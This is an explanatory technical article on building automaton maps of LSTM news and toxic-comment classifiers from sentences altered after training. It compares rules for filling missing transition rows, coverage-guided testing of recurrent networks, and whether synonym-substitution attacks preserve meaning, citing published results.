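Wei and colleagues write that they use altered sentences "in the testing phase" to make the map more precise, not to improve the classifier. "Testing phase" here means that training is over and the classifier's weights no longer change. They alter the training sentences, run them through the finished classifier and build the map from the results. They use the unaltered test sentences only to check how often the map and the classifier agree.

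Altering the training titles keeps that check fair. If the map came from altered copies of the test titles, about half the words in each copy would still be in their original places, so the map would already contain information about the titles used to score it. The drawback of using training titles is that a classifier may be more confident about them than about new ones. A developer could avoid both problems by altering a separate set of titles, which would be easy to collect because they would not need labels.

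### Why the model should stay fixed

The main argument for altering sentences after training is that further training would produce a different model from the one the developer set out to study. A developer might try to fill the missing rows for "appreciate" by training the classifier on altered sentences that contain the word. But this training adjusts weights that the network uses for every word, so the output traces of other sentences change too. The clusters may move, and rows that were already complete may no longer be accurate.

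Training on altered sentences also changes the response the developer wanted to observe, because it pushes the output for each altered sentence towards the label of the original. If the classifier then responds sensibly to "appreciate", this may only show that the extra training worked. It does not show how the earlier version handled the word, which matters if that version is already sorting news or flagging comments.

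A developer can still train a model on altered sentences and then probe the finished model with new ones. The results will describe the model in use. If the probes reveal a fault and the developer retrains the model to fix it, they need to run the probes again because the old results no longer apply.

### Could the responses be arbitrary?

The main objection to altering sentences after training is that the classifier may never have learned how to respond to such edits. The clearest case is the unknown-word token, which Wei and colleagues introduce as a new word that does not appear in the original dataset. Unless the classifier encountered the token in some other way, training never adjusted the token's vector, which may still contain the random numbers it started with. Two classifiers with different starting numbers could then be equally accurate on ordinary titles but respond quite differently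 to the token, so the token's transition matrix would partly reflect those starting numbers.

This problem affects synonym replacement less, because each replacement comes from the classifier's vocabulary. But training may have barely changed the vectors of words that occur only once or twice in the training set, and the map most needs more data for these words. Starting from word vectors learned on a larger body of text would help.

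An arbitrary response can still matter. New names often appear in the news, and a classifier with a fixed vocabulary typically replaces each with the unknown-word token. If it then misclassifies the story, readers will see the wrong topic whether or not training caused the mistake. A title with more than half its words changed is much less likely to occur in practice, so a strange response to it is weaker evidence of a fault. Some researchers train on altered inputs from the start to make later responses less arbitrary, as in Counterfactual Training, but this again produces a different model.

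A developer can check how arbitrary the responses are by training several copies of the classifier from different random starting points and running the same probes on each. If the copies agree on ordinary titles but not on altered ones, training does not determine how this type of classifier responds to the edits. The map would still describe the copy in use, but the developer should not expect its new rows to hold after retraining.

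## What do altered sentences add to a map of the classifier?

Altered sentences enter the map in the same way as ordinary ones, by adding transitions to each word's table of counts. To turn the counts into probabilities, Wei and colleagues divide each entry by the total for its row. If T[i, j] is the number of times a word took the classifier from state i to state j, and there are n states, the estimated probability of that transition is

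E[i, j] = T[i, j] / (T[i, 1] + T[i, 2] + … + T[i, n]).

A missing row has a total of zero, so the developer has to fill it by some other rule. An altered sentence can replace that rule's guess with an observation, which can improve the map a lot if the guess was poor but may change very little if it was good.

### Ways to fill a missing row

The simplest rule leaves the zeros in place, and the resulting loss of weight kept the consistency rate to 26% for news titles and 57% for comments. About half of the test comments are toxic, so a program that gave every comment the same label would score almost as high on comments.

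Uniform filling gives every state the same probability (0.025 with 40 states). This keeps the weight from disappearing, but it loses the information from earlier words. If a title so far is almost certainly health news and the next word has a missing row there, the automaton spreads its weight evenly over all 40 states, including those for sport and business.

Both Zhang's and Wei's groups trace uniform filling to *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019), which adapts L* to networks that predict the next symbol. But that paper's main algorithm uses a more informative method than uniform filling. It takes the most likely known string in a state, adds the missing symbol, runs the network on the result and looks for a state that matches the response. The paper calls the uniform distribution "fairest" only when explaining how large a difference between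 two probabilities the algorithm should ignore.

A developer could query the news classifier directly in a similar way, by taking one sentence beginning for each of the 40 states it can end in and adding each of the 20,317 words to it. This leaves no row empty but takes 812,680 steps, about four times as many as one pass through the dataset. Altered sentences fill far fewer rows, but they usually replace a word with one of its neighbours, so the combination is more likely to resemble real text.

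Zhang and colleagues fill a missing row by copying one from a similar word, a method they call synonym transition. When their automaton reaches a missing row, the program lists the words that the classifier has read in that state, picks the one with the nearest word vector and uses its row. They reason that "good" and "great" should have similar effects after "this film is". The rule works less well in a state that the classifier rarely enters, because even the nearest word on a short list may mean something quite different.

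Synonym transition assumes that the classifier treats "appreciate" as it treats "like". Synonym replacement tests this assumption by replacing "like" with "appreciate" in a sentence and recording the classifier's output.

The rule that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022 keeps the word and borrows from other states instead. It rests on two observations: states with similar label probabilities tend to respond similarly to a word, and many words leave the classifier's output almost unchanged. The filled row is

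E[i, j] = β × (Σₖ e^(−M[i, k]) × T[k, j]) / (Σₗ Σₖ e^(−M[i, k]) × T[k, l]) + (1 − β) × δ[i, j].

M[i, k] is the Euclidean distance between the centres of states i and k, so nearer states get more weight. δ[i, j] is 1 if i and j are the same state and 0 otherwise. The reference rate, β, is the share of the row that comes from other states, and the remaining 1 − β is a chance of staying in the same state.

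In Wei and colleagues' three-state example, the counts for a word are 1, 3, 0 in state 1 and 1, 1, 0 in state 2, and the third row is empty. They set β to 0.5 and suppose that state 1 is near enough to state 3 to get twice the weight of state 2. The calculation has three steps:

1. Double the counts from state 1 and add those from state 2, which gives 3, 7, 0.
2. Divide by the total of 10, which gives 0.3, 0.7, 0.
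3. Halve these values and add a 0.5 chance of staying in state 3, which gives 0.15, 0.35, 0.5.

The first step adds counts rather than probabilities, so a state where the word appeared often has more influence. In the example, state 1 contributes 8 of the 10 units, although distance alone would give it two-thirds of the weight.

Distance has a limited effect on the weights. Each centre is a set of probabilities that add up to 1, so two centres can be at most √2 apart, and the smallest possible weight is e^(−√2), or about 0.24. A state with the opposite prediction therefore counts about a quarter as much as an identical one, and outweighs it if the word appeared there five times as often.

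Distance has no effect for a word that the classifier has processed in only one state, because the same weight appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels. With β set to 0.3, as in Wei and colleagues' main experiments, a word processed only once gets the same guess in all its missing rows, a 30% chance of moving to the one observed destination and a 70% chance of staying in the current state. Since about half of the news vocabulary occurs at most twice, much of the map consists of guesses like this.

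The formula also fails for a word that never appeared, because both sums are zero. The automaton then has to use the unknown-word token's matrix.

### What one new observation changes

Suppose an altered sentence makes the classifier read the word in state 3, and the classifier then moves to state 2. The result follows from Wei and colleagues' formulas, although they do not work through this case. The third row of counts changes from 0, 0, 0 to 0, 1, 0. The row is no longer missing, so the program divides it by its total of 1, and the estimate changes from (0.15, 0.35, 0.5) to (0, 1, 0).

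The new row is better evidence because it records what happened in state 3, while the old row was estimated from the word's effect in other states. If the classifier always moves from state 3 to state 2 on this word, the old row gave the correct destination a probability of only 0.35.

But one observation doesn't justify certainty. The classifier is deterministic, but its transitions from a state vary because many different beginnings share that state, and one sentence has only one of them. If the true probabilities were 0.15, 0.35 and 0.5, the old guess would have been exactly right, and changing the row to fit any single observation would make it worse. Even ten observations would leave a standard error of about 16 percentage points on a transition with a true probability of 50%. The beginning of an altered sentence may also differ from ordinary beginnings in the same state, so more altered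 sentences would not necessarily correct the row.

Wei and colleagues' method then reduces this certainty by replacing each word's matrix E with α × I + (1 − α) × E, where I is the matrix that leaves every state unchanged. This step is meant to preserve some of the context from earlier words, which the automaton otherwise loses quickly. With α = 0.2, as in their example, the guessed row becomes (0.12, 0.28, 0.6), and the row based on one observation becomes (0, 0.8, 0.2). However, the adjustment is equally strong whether a row is based on one observation or a thousand, so it does not account for the strength of the evidence.

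Dagan, Lee and Pereira (1999) faced a similar problem in *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities* when they estimated how likely one word is to follow another. They warn that frequencies are unreliable for small counts as well as zero counts, and describe two standard remedies. Interpolation blends the observed frequencies with another estimate, and discounting lowers the probabilities of observed events to leave room for unseen ones.

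A developer could use interpolation in the map by counting the filled row as, say, two observations. The new row would be (2 × (0.15, 0.35, 0.5) + (0, 1, 0)) / 3, or about (0.10, 0.57, 0.33). The estimate moves towards state 2 without ruling out the other states, and the filled row loses influence as real observations accumulate.

A cruder safeguard is to ignore rare observations. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) extract automata that rewrite words, for example by turning "run" into "runs". They too add artificial inputs after training, because the training strings are very unlikely to show every transition. When two transitions conflict, their program removes one that falls below a minimum count. This would not help with the third row in the example, where the only observation has nothing to conflict with. Discarding everything observed only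 once could also do harm. Dagan and colleagues found that their similarity-based estimates became noticeably worse when they left out word pairs that occurred exactly once.

New observations can also distort the ranking of influential words. Wei and colleagues score a word by averaging how far it shifts the label probabilities from each state, weighted by how common the state is. With β = 0.3, a word that the classifier has read once gets only 30% of its observed effect in the missing rows, because the other 70% is the probability of staying in the same state. Rows with real observations don't shrink the effect this way.

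Two rare words with the same effect on the classifier could therefore get different scores. If one is a neighbour of a common word, the algorithm inserts it often, which fills more of its rows with observations and raises its score. The other word's score stays low because the algorithm never inserts it. A developer comparing rankings from before and after the change would need to check how many of each word's rows contain observations.

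### How closely does the map match the classifier?

Wei and colleagues tested their maps on two LSTMs, which are recurrent networks designed to retain information over long sequences. They trained the news classifier on about 20,000 titles and tested its map on 8,000 others. For the comment classifier, they split 50,000 comments four to one into training and test sets. On their test sets, the news classifier was 81% accurate and the comment classifier was 90% accurate.

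The consistency rate is the main measure of a map's quality. It counts only the label with the highest probability, so Wei and colleagues also report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares all the probabilities. Let P be the automaton's probabilities for a sentence, Q the classifier's, and A the average of the two. The divergence is

½ × Σ P log(P/A) + ½ × Σ Q log(Q/A),

where each sum runs over the labels. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69, when they have no label in common.

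The two measures can disagree. If the classifier gives a comment a 90% chance of being toxic and the automaton gives it 60%, they assign the same label, but their divergence is about 0.06. If the figures are 51% and 49%, they assign different labels, but their divergence is 0.0002.

| Filling rule and other steps | News: same label | News: divergence | News: seconds | Comments: same label | Comments: divergence | Comments: seconds |
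|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 26% | 0.25 | 47 | 57% | 0.09 | 167 |
| Uniform | 60% | 0.21 | 56 | 86% | 0.06 | 180 |
| Mix of states | 80% | 0.10 | 70 | 91% | 0.02 | 200 |
| Uniform, context | 71% | 0.22 | 64 | 89% | 0.06 | 191 |
| Mix of states, context | 82% | 0.13 | 78 | 92% | 0.03 | 211 |
| Uniform, context, altered sentences | 76% | 0.18 | 81 | 91% | 0.05 | 295 |
| Mix of states, context, altered sentences | 84% | 0.12 | 85 | 94% | 0.02 | 315 |

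"Context" in the table means the α adjustment, and the times cover everything from recording transitions to testing the map.

The filling rule made the largest difference. Replacing uniform rows with a mix of other states' rows raised the consistency rate from 60% to 80% for news titles and from 86% to 91% for comments. Adding altered sentences to the best map without them raised the rate by 2 points on each dataset. With uniform filling, they raised it by 5 points for news titles and 2 for comments. We would expect this larger gain for news if observations help most where they replace poor guesses.

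In their text, Wei and colleagues report a total improvement of 22% for news, but the consistency rates of 60% and 84% differ by 24 points. If the steps are counted in the order they were added, the filling rule accounts for 20 of these points, the context adjustment for 2 and altered sentences for 2. Altered sentences added less time than the filling rule for news titles (7 seconds compared with 14), but more for comments (104 seconds compared with 20).

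Much of the filling rule's success may come from keeping the state unchanged rather than from borrowing from the rows of other states. Wei and colleagues tried values of β from 0.1 to 0.9 and got the best results below 0.5, where a filled row mostly leaves the state unchanged. The context adjustment only increases the chance that the state stays the same, yet it raised the uniform map for news by 11 points. They did not try β = 0, which would have shown how much the rows of other states add.

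The context adjustment has a drawback, since it changes rows that already contain good data. In the three-state example, the word put the classifier in state 1 on one of four occasions, but the adjusted map gives this a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.25. On the real datasets, adjusting the best maps raised label agreement but also raised divergence, from 0.10 to 0.13 for news and from 0.02 to 0.03 for comments. Altered sentences raised label agreement and lowered divergence, which is better evidence that they made the map more accurate, although the divergence for news stayed above 0.10.

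With a gain of 2 points, the automaton and the classifier agree on about 160 more news titles. Disagreements fall by about a ninth for news (from 18% to 16%) and by a quarter for comments (from 8% to 6%). The published rates are rounded, so the true gains could be between 1 and 3 points. K-means also usually starts from random centres, and the algorithm draws its edits at random. Wei and colleagues report one result for each setting, so we don't know how much the gain would vary between runs.

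Zhang and colleagues' earlier results for synonym transition look similar. On news titles, their automaton agreed with the classifier 77% of the time with synonym transition and 50% with uniform filling. On comments, the rates were 86% and 77%. Those maps used clusters of hidden states, though. With clusters of output probabilities, as in Wei and colleagues' maps, synonym transition reached 75% on news titles and 83% on comments, compared with 56% and 77% for uniform filling.

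The gains over uniform filling were 19 and 6 points for synonym transition, and 20 and 5 for the mix of states. The two groups trained different networks and clustered the outputs differently, so these figures don't show which rule is more accurate. The mix of states appears to be much faster. It added 14 seconds to the time for news titles. Synonym transition added about 248 seconds, raising the time from about 8 seconds to 256, because the program has to search for a neighbour each time the automaton reaches a missing row.

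Neither group tested synonym transition together with altered sentences. Testing them together would be informative because both methods rely on neighbouring word vectors. If the classifier treats neighbouring words alike, an altered sentence should produce a transition similar to the one the rule would copy. Large differences would identify words that the classifier treats differently from their neighbours.

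### Where could the gain come from?

Wei and colleagues always apply synonym replacement and word dropout together, so their results do not show how much each contributes. Dropout might account for most of the gain. Even if the synonyms added nothing, the unknown-word token's matrix could improve agreement on titles with names that appear only in the test set. Maps built with only one type of edit would separate the two effects.

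The experiments also lack a control that adds the same number of new, unaltered titles. An altered copy of the dataset supplies thousands of new transitions, so some of the gain may come from having more data. Altered sentences can also move the cluster centres, since k-means groups their outputs with the others, so the abstract states may differ between the maps built with and without them.

Wei and colleagues don't report how many missing rows the altered sentences filled, which would help to explain the gain. One altered copy of the news dataset has 205,927 transitions, so it could fill at most about a quarter of the map's 812,680 rows, and only if every transition landed in a different missing row. Common words account for so many of the transitions that the true share must be much lower, and most rows in the improved map are therefore still guesses.

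High agreement can also arise without a faithful map. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate must assign the same label to at least 80% of sentences, because each is wrong on only 10%. For two classifiers with 81% accuracy, the minimum is 62%. A classifier that worked nothing like the comment network could therefore reach a consistency rate of 80% or more through accuracy alone. The sentences that the network gets wrong are a stricter test, because the automaton can match the network there only by making the same mistakes.

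### Would the map work on unusual sentences?

Wei and colleagues built the map partly from altered sentences but measured agreement only on ordinary ones. Ordinary titles contain some rare words, so the test covers part of what the altered sentences were meant to improve, but it seldom covers a familiar word in an unusual state. The 2-point gain could therefore understate the benefit of altered sentences, because any improvement in those states would hardly affect the score.

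Dagan and colleagues' method reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 20% for word pairs that were absent from the training data, but by only 2.4% over the whole test sample. The absent pairs made up 10.6% of that sample. A separate consistency rate for sentences that pass through newly filled rows would show whether there is a similar effect in the map.

The map could also be much less accurate on unusual sentences than its overall score suggests. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict closing brackets, then simplified part of each network by replacing its internal vectors with the nearest k-means centres. They compared the simplified and original networks using the same two kinds of measure, matching predictions and Jensen–Shannon divergence. The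 simplified networks matched the originals well on bracket patterns from the training data but less well on new patterns and deeper nesting, even though the originals handled the new patterns almost perfectly.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the gap might shrink if the data used for clustering included unusual inputs. Altered sentences are much like such inputs, so there is some reason to expect them to help. Friedman and colleagues also warn that some features may be too faint for a simplified model to capture even when the data include them. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, makes the broader point that explanations can give an illusion of understanding when researchers check them only on the kind of data used to produce them.

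Random tests can miss such failures even when they go beyond real text. Weiss and colleagues point out that if a network rejects nearly every string, a very simple automaton will agree with it on almost any random sample. On balanced brackets, as with the email network, their directed search found differences that random sampling of up to 1,000 strings of each length missed.

A more direct test would compare the transitions themselves. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial process with four hidden states and known transition probabilities. He clustered the networks' internal activations, estimated a transition matrix from the clusters and measured the average divergence between its rows and those of the true matrix. In the easiest setting this was 0.114, compared with 0.379 when he shuffled the state labels. But an untrained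 network scored 0.120, so this match did not show that training had created the structure. In a harder setting the trained networks did better than the untrained ones, by 0.221 to 0.271.

The news classifier has no known transition matrix to compare with, but a developer could still test the filling rules by hiding a row with many observations, filling it by each rule and seeing which result comes closest to the observed frequencies. They could also estimate the hidden row from altered sentences to see whether those sentences give similar transitions. Both tests require words common enough to have many observations, so the results might not hold for rare words.

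The developer could also use the map's errors to choose new sentences. In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud propose a method that looks for strings on which the automaton and the network give different outputs, adds parts of those strings to its data and rebuilds the automaton. They have not yet implemented it. A simpler version for news titles would run many altered sentences through both the automaton and the classifier and examine the ones on which they disagree. Some of these sentences should go into the new map and the rest into a separate test set, so that the next check is fair.

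## Does reaching more transitions make a better test?

An altered sentence that takes the classifier through a new transition might also expose a fault, so a developer may want such sentences for testing as well as for improving the map. Software testers have long measured how much of a program their tests run, usually as coverage. If a program has 200 lines and the tests run 150 of them, coverage is 75%. The tests cannot reveal a fault in the other 50 lines, which is why *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) describes higher coverage as a better chance of finding problems. But a test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault, because the line may fail only on certain inputs or the tester may not know the right answer.

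Line coverage is little use for testing a neural network because the network runs the same code for almost every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead measures neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Together, the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

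Neuron coverage ignores the order of events, which matters in a recurrent network. *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) therefore measured coverage of states and transitions.

### State and transition coverage

DeepStellar first runs the training data through the trained network and records the hidden state at every step. It compresses these vectors to a few dimensions and divides each dimension into equal intervals to form a grid. Each cell that the training data reaches is an abstract state. The maps of Wei and colleagues use clusters of output probabilities instead, but coverage works the same way for both.

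Let S be the set of states that the training data reached and S′ the set that the tests reached. State coverage is the share of S that the tests also reached:

|S′ ∩ S| / |S|.

Transition coverage counts pairs of successive states instead of individual states. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, the training data reaches four states, here called A, B, C and D, through six transitions: A→B, B→A, B→B, B→C, B→D and D→D. Suppose we test this network with one ordinary sentence and then add two altered copies.

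| Sentence added | States in order | State coverage so far | Transition coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | A, B, B, C | 3/4 = 75% | 3/6 = 50% |
| First altered copy | A, B, D, D | 4/4 = 100% | 5/6 = 83% |
| Second altered copy | A, B, C, A | 4/4 = 100% | 5/6 = 83% |

The second copy triggers C→A, which never occurred in training, but coverage stays the same because the formula counts only transitions from training. DeepStellar separately measures states outside the training set, but not new transitions between familiar states. Its transition coverage therefore measures how thoroughly the tests repeat known behaviour, and leaves out much of the new behaviour that altered sentences are meant to trigger.

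Transition coverage also ignores which word caused a transition. If "like" has already taken the classifier from state 3 to state 2, a test in which "appreciate" does the same adds nothing to transition coverage, although it fills a missing row in the map. A developer could instead measure row coverage, the share of word-state combinations that the tests have reached. In Wei and colleagues' three-state example, the word has two of its three rows filled, and one altered sentence could fill the third. *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by the DeepStellar group, proposed a similar measure based on states and inputs, but its experiments tested only state coverage.

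Row coverage also meets the conditions that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) set for any coverage measure in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*: new tests never lower it, their order doesn't matter, and it has a known maximum. This holds only while the states stay the same. Altered sentences can shift the clusters, so a developer comparing coverage before and after adding them would have to use the same clusters for both counts.

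### Searching for new states

A coverage-guided testing program alters an input, runs it through the network and checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, the program saves the input as a failure. If the answer is right but the input reached a new state or transition, the program puts the input back in the queue to alter again.

DeepCruiser applied this method to DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser with a recurrent network. It started with 100 recordings and changed features such as volume, speed and background noise. After 12 hours, state coverage had risen from 26.1% to 43.2% on a coarse grid and from 5.5% to 28.4% on a fine one. The recordings and the network were the same for both grids, so a coverage percentage means little unless we know how finely the developer divided the states.

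In a separate experiment with 10,000 altered recordings, those that reached more unfamiliar states than their originals tended to have more transcription errors. Heavy distortion could both change the network's path and make the words harder to hear, so this correlation does not show that new states cause errors. The researchers limited the changes to keep the speech clear, but acknowledged that some apparent errors could still come from unclear audio.

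DeepStellar compared several search methods on two small recurrent networks that classify MNIST digits. Each search started from 100 correctly classified images and ran for six hours, and the results are averages of five runs. This table shows the results for the first network, an LSTM:

| Search method | State coverage | Transition coverage | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 54.6% | 15.1% | – |
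| Guided by state coverage | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 |
| Guided by transition coverage | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 |
| Random changes | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 |

Both of DeepStellar's guided searches found far more failures than random changes did, but the number of failures did not rise with transition coverage. The search guided by transitions covered nearly all transitions, yet found less than half as many failures as the search guided by states. Random changes also covered more transitions than the state-guided search, but found a fortieth as many failures.

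The guided searches' advantage over random changes was much smaller on the second network, a GRU (another type of recurrent network). There the state-guided search found 69,777 failures, the transition-guided search 35,228 and random changes 19,738. Du and colleagues do not explain why random changes found nine times as many failures on the GRU as on the LSTM, when the two networks were almost equally accurate.

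These counts are also a poor measure of how many different faults the networks have. The 87,596 failures came from 100 images, or about 876 per image, and many could be slight variations on the same mistake. Fixing one weakness might remove hundreds of them.

### Does coverage rise because of errors?

Adding inputs that cause errors usually raises coverage, but adding any new inputs can do the same. In DeepStellar's speech experiments, 100 original recordings covered 23.5% of the transitions on one grid. Adding 1,100 slightly altered recordings raised this to 37.9%, while adding 1,100 adversarial recordings, built to make the system hear a chosen command, raised it to 44.0%. The slightly altered recordings therefore produced about 70% of the increase that the adversarial ones did. They also led to slightly higher state coverage (74.5% against 74.1%).

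*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly on transformers, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. The study measured coverage of neurons and groups of neurons rather than transitions. For the classification tasks, it started with 5,000 correctly classified texts and added either 5,000 altered copies that changed the model's prediction or 5,000 that did not. Both sets of copies used similar kinds of edits, so any extra coverage from the first set should reflect the errors.

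Error-causing edits added very little coverage beyond what harmless edits added. One of the measures Ren and colleagues used is the share of neurons that a test pushes above their highest value in training. In the decoder-only models, such as Llama-2, harmless edits raised this share by 21.8 percentage points and error-causing edits by 22.6. Across all models and measures, they reported 0.32% extra coverage from errors, while averaging their detailed results gives about 0.2 percentage points. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage does respond to errors, but far too weakly for a developer to judge a test set by it.

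They also used coverage to guide a search, with synonym replacement as one of the edits. Out of 10,000 altered texts for classification, random editing produced 1,589 that changed the model's prediction. Guiding the search by neuron coverage produced 1,604, and guiding it by three measures together produced 2,045, 29% more than random editing.

Some of that gain may come from repeated editing rather than coverage. The random method edited the original texts, while the guided search also edited texts it had already altered. Repeated edits can take a text further from its original meaning, and a changed prediction may then be correct. A fairer comparison would let the random method re-edit the same number of its own altered texts, chosen without regard to coverage.

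### What critics and defenders say

Neuron coverage attracted criticism soon after it became popular. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its conclusion in its title. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) examined whether neuron coverage is a meaningful goal for testing, and *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (2023) credits their study with refuting its use as a measure of diversity. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and Bagherzadeh (2021) add that a few inputs are usually enough to reach high neuron coverage. They also note that researchers have mostly validated coverage measures on artificial adversarial inputs, which does not show that the measures help find faults when the inputs are natural.

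Defenders reply that better measures can still show whether a test set is varied. *NPC* (2022) measures coverage of paths through a network, and reports that this coverage generally rises as a test set's predictions spread more evenly over the labels. The relationship was strong for sets of 500 inputs, but sometimes reversed for sets of 100. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposes a measure of how widely neurons' outputs vary, and judges it partly by whether thousands of real examples score higher than slightly altered copies of 100 examples.

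Kim and colleagues object that variety and coverage are different. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the new set still contains both original tests. The measure's designers suggested updating the score only when it rises, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

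Ren and colleagues' results support the defenders on variety. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, coverage was higher for varied real texts than for sets made by altering a few of them. For BERT, 5,000 real texts pushed 49.8% of neurons above their highest training value. A set of equal size made from a few texts and their altered copies reached 32.4%, and a larger set of such copies reached 42.5%.

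Anyone altering sentences will do better to start with many different titles, as Wei and colleagues do by altering the whole training set, than to make many copies of a few. But this doesn't show that a more varied test will find more faults.

### What could a new transition be?

Suppose the news classifier has read "hospital" and is in a state that strongly favours health. The next word could fill a missing row in several ways:

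- **Rare but real behaviour.** The word is "Gaddafi", and the classifier moves towards world news. A journalist could write such a title, and the response is sensible.
- **A fault.** The word is "lockout", one of the words that push this classifier hardest towards sport. If it labels "hospital lockout leaves nurses unpaid" as sport, it has made a mistake that a reader would notice.
- **A response to text nobody would write.** The word is "appreciate", and the title continues with two unknown-word tokens. The classifier still moves to some state, but there is no sensible answer to compare it with.

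Each of these would add one row to the map's 812,680, so each would raise row coverage by the same amount. We also can't identify the fault from the transition alone. The classifier might lean towards sport after "lockout" and then return to health or business after "nurses", and the final label could still be right.

Taking one sentence beginning per state and appending each vocabulary word in turn would give full row coverage, but many of those tests would be nonsense. DeepStellar's transition coverage largely avoids this problem because it counts only transitions seen in training. For the same reason, it would not count a new response to "Gaddafi" or "lockout" if the training data had never triggered that transition.

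Transitions that ordinary text already reaches can also be faulty, such as the classifier's odd link between "crackers" and health. Reaching more transitions would not reveal this fault. Someone has to look at the link and decide that it makes no sense.

Coverage is still useful for deciding what to test. A developer can list the common words that the classifier has never processed in a health state, write or generate plausible titles that make it do so, and check the final labels. To judge a set of altered sentences, they could sample 200 new transitions at random and ask readers whether anyone might write the sentence that produced each one, and if so, what label it should have. If readers rejected 150 of the sentences as nonsense, the developer would learn little about how the classifier treats real news from about three-quarters of the added coverage.

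## Does a synonym keep the meaning, the label and the model's response?

We can tell whether a classifier has mislabeled an altered sentence only if we know the correct label. Developers usually reuse the original sentence's label, assuming that synonyms don't change the meaning. But replacing a word raises three separate questions: whether the new word means the same thing in that sentence, whether the correct label stays the same, and whether the classifier responds the same way.

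A synonym can keep a passage's meaning but change its correct label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" may have this effect. Author detection has a similar problem. Duncan, Fallas and colleagues (2021), in *The Sensitivity of Word Embeddings-based Author Detection Models to Semantic-preserving Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced words in novels by Agatha Christie and two other crime writers to test classifiers that recognise an author's work. Word choice is part of the evidence for who wrote a text, so a drop in a classifier's confidence after the swaps may be justified.

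The label can also stay the same while the meaning changes. If we replace "Djokovic" in a headline with another tennis player's name, the headline means something different but still belongs under sport.

A developer who uses synonyms to look for faults needs the meaning and the correct label to stay the same, so that a change in the classifier's prediction indicates a fault. If "horrible" replaces "fantastic" in a film review, the correct label changes too, so a classifier that switches from positive to negative is working properly.

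### How many neighbours are synonyms?

A word's nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors can be synonyms, opposites or merely related words, such as "hospital" for "doctor". Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took words that an attack (a program that searches for swaps that change a classifier's answer) had replaced in news stories. They used WordNet to count the synonyms among each word's 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors, which are adjusted to push antonyms apart.

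On average, only 1.23 of the 30 neighbours were synonyms of the original word in any of its senses, and 0.22 fitted its sense in the story. Another 1.55 were other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". The adjustment kept antonyms out of the lists, but about 27 of the 30 words were neither synonyms nor forms of the original. BERT's suggestions were worse, with at most 0.14 synonyms of the right sense and an occasional antonym.

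Wei and colleagues use the five nearest candidates rather than 30, and these should be better than the rest. But even if all the synonyms that Chiang and Lee found were among the nearest five, they would fill only a quarter of the list, and those with the right sense would fill about 4%. WordNet may be a stricter standard than a test of a topic classifier needs, though, because replacing one disease with another changes a headline's meaning but rarely its topic.

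A thesaurus excludes unrelated words but can still supply a synonym for the wrong sense. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to praise, and "commend" is a reasonable substitute. WordNet also lists "urge" and "advocate", which fit "recommend" only when it means to push for something. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps by PWWS, an attack that takes words from WordNet without checking their sense. About 75% used a synonym for the wrong sense, and only 20% used one for the right sense. A program labeled the sense of each word, so these figures probably include some labeling errors.

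### What do readers think?

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate how far they agreed that an attack's changes preserved a review's meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. TextFooler, an attack that uses counter-fitted vectors, averaged 3.28, and another attack averaged 2.70. In one case, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, and many readers would also judge the new text negative.

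Two later studies covered more attacks. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed people individual swaps in short extracts and asked whether each change preserved the meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label whole reviews as positive or negative, and to rate how well altered reviews kept the original meaning. Four attacks appear in both studies:

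| Attack | Source of new words | Swaps judged to keep the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Altered reviews labelled correctly (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Meaning score, 1 to 4 (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 24% | 86% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13% | 75% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 7% | 71% | 2.07 |
| BAE | BERT | 3% | 55% | 1.70 |

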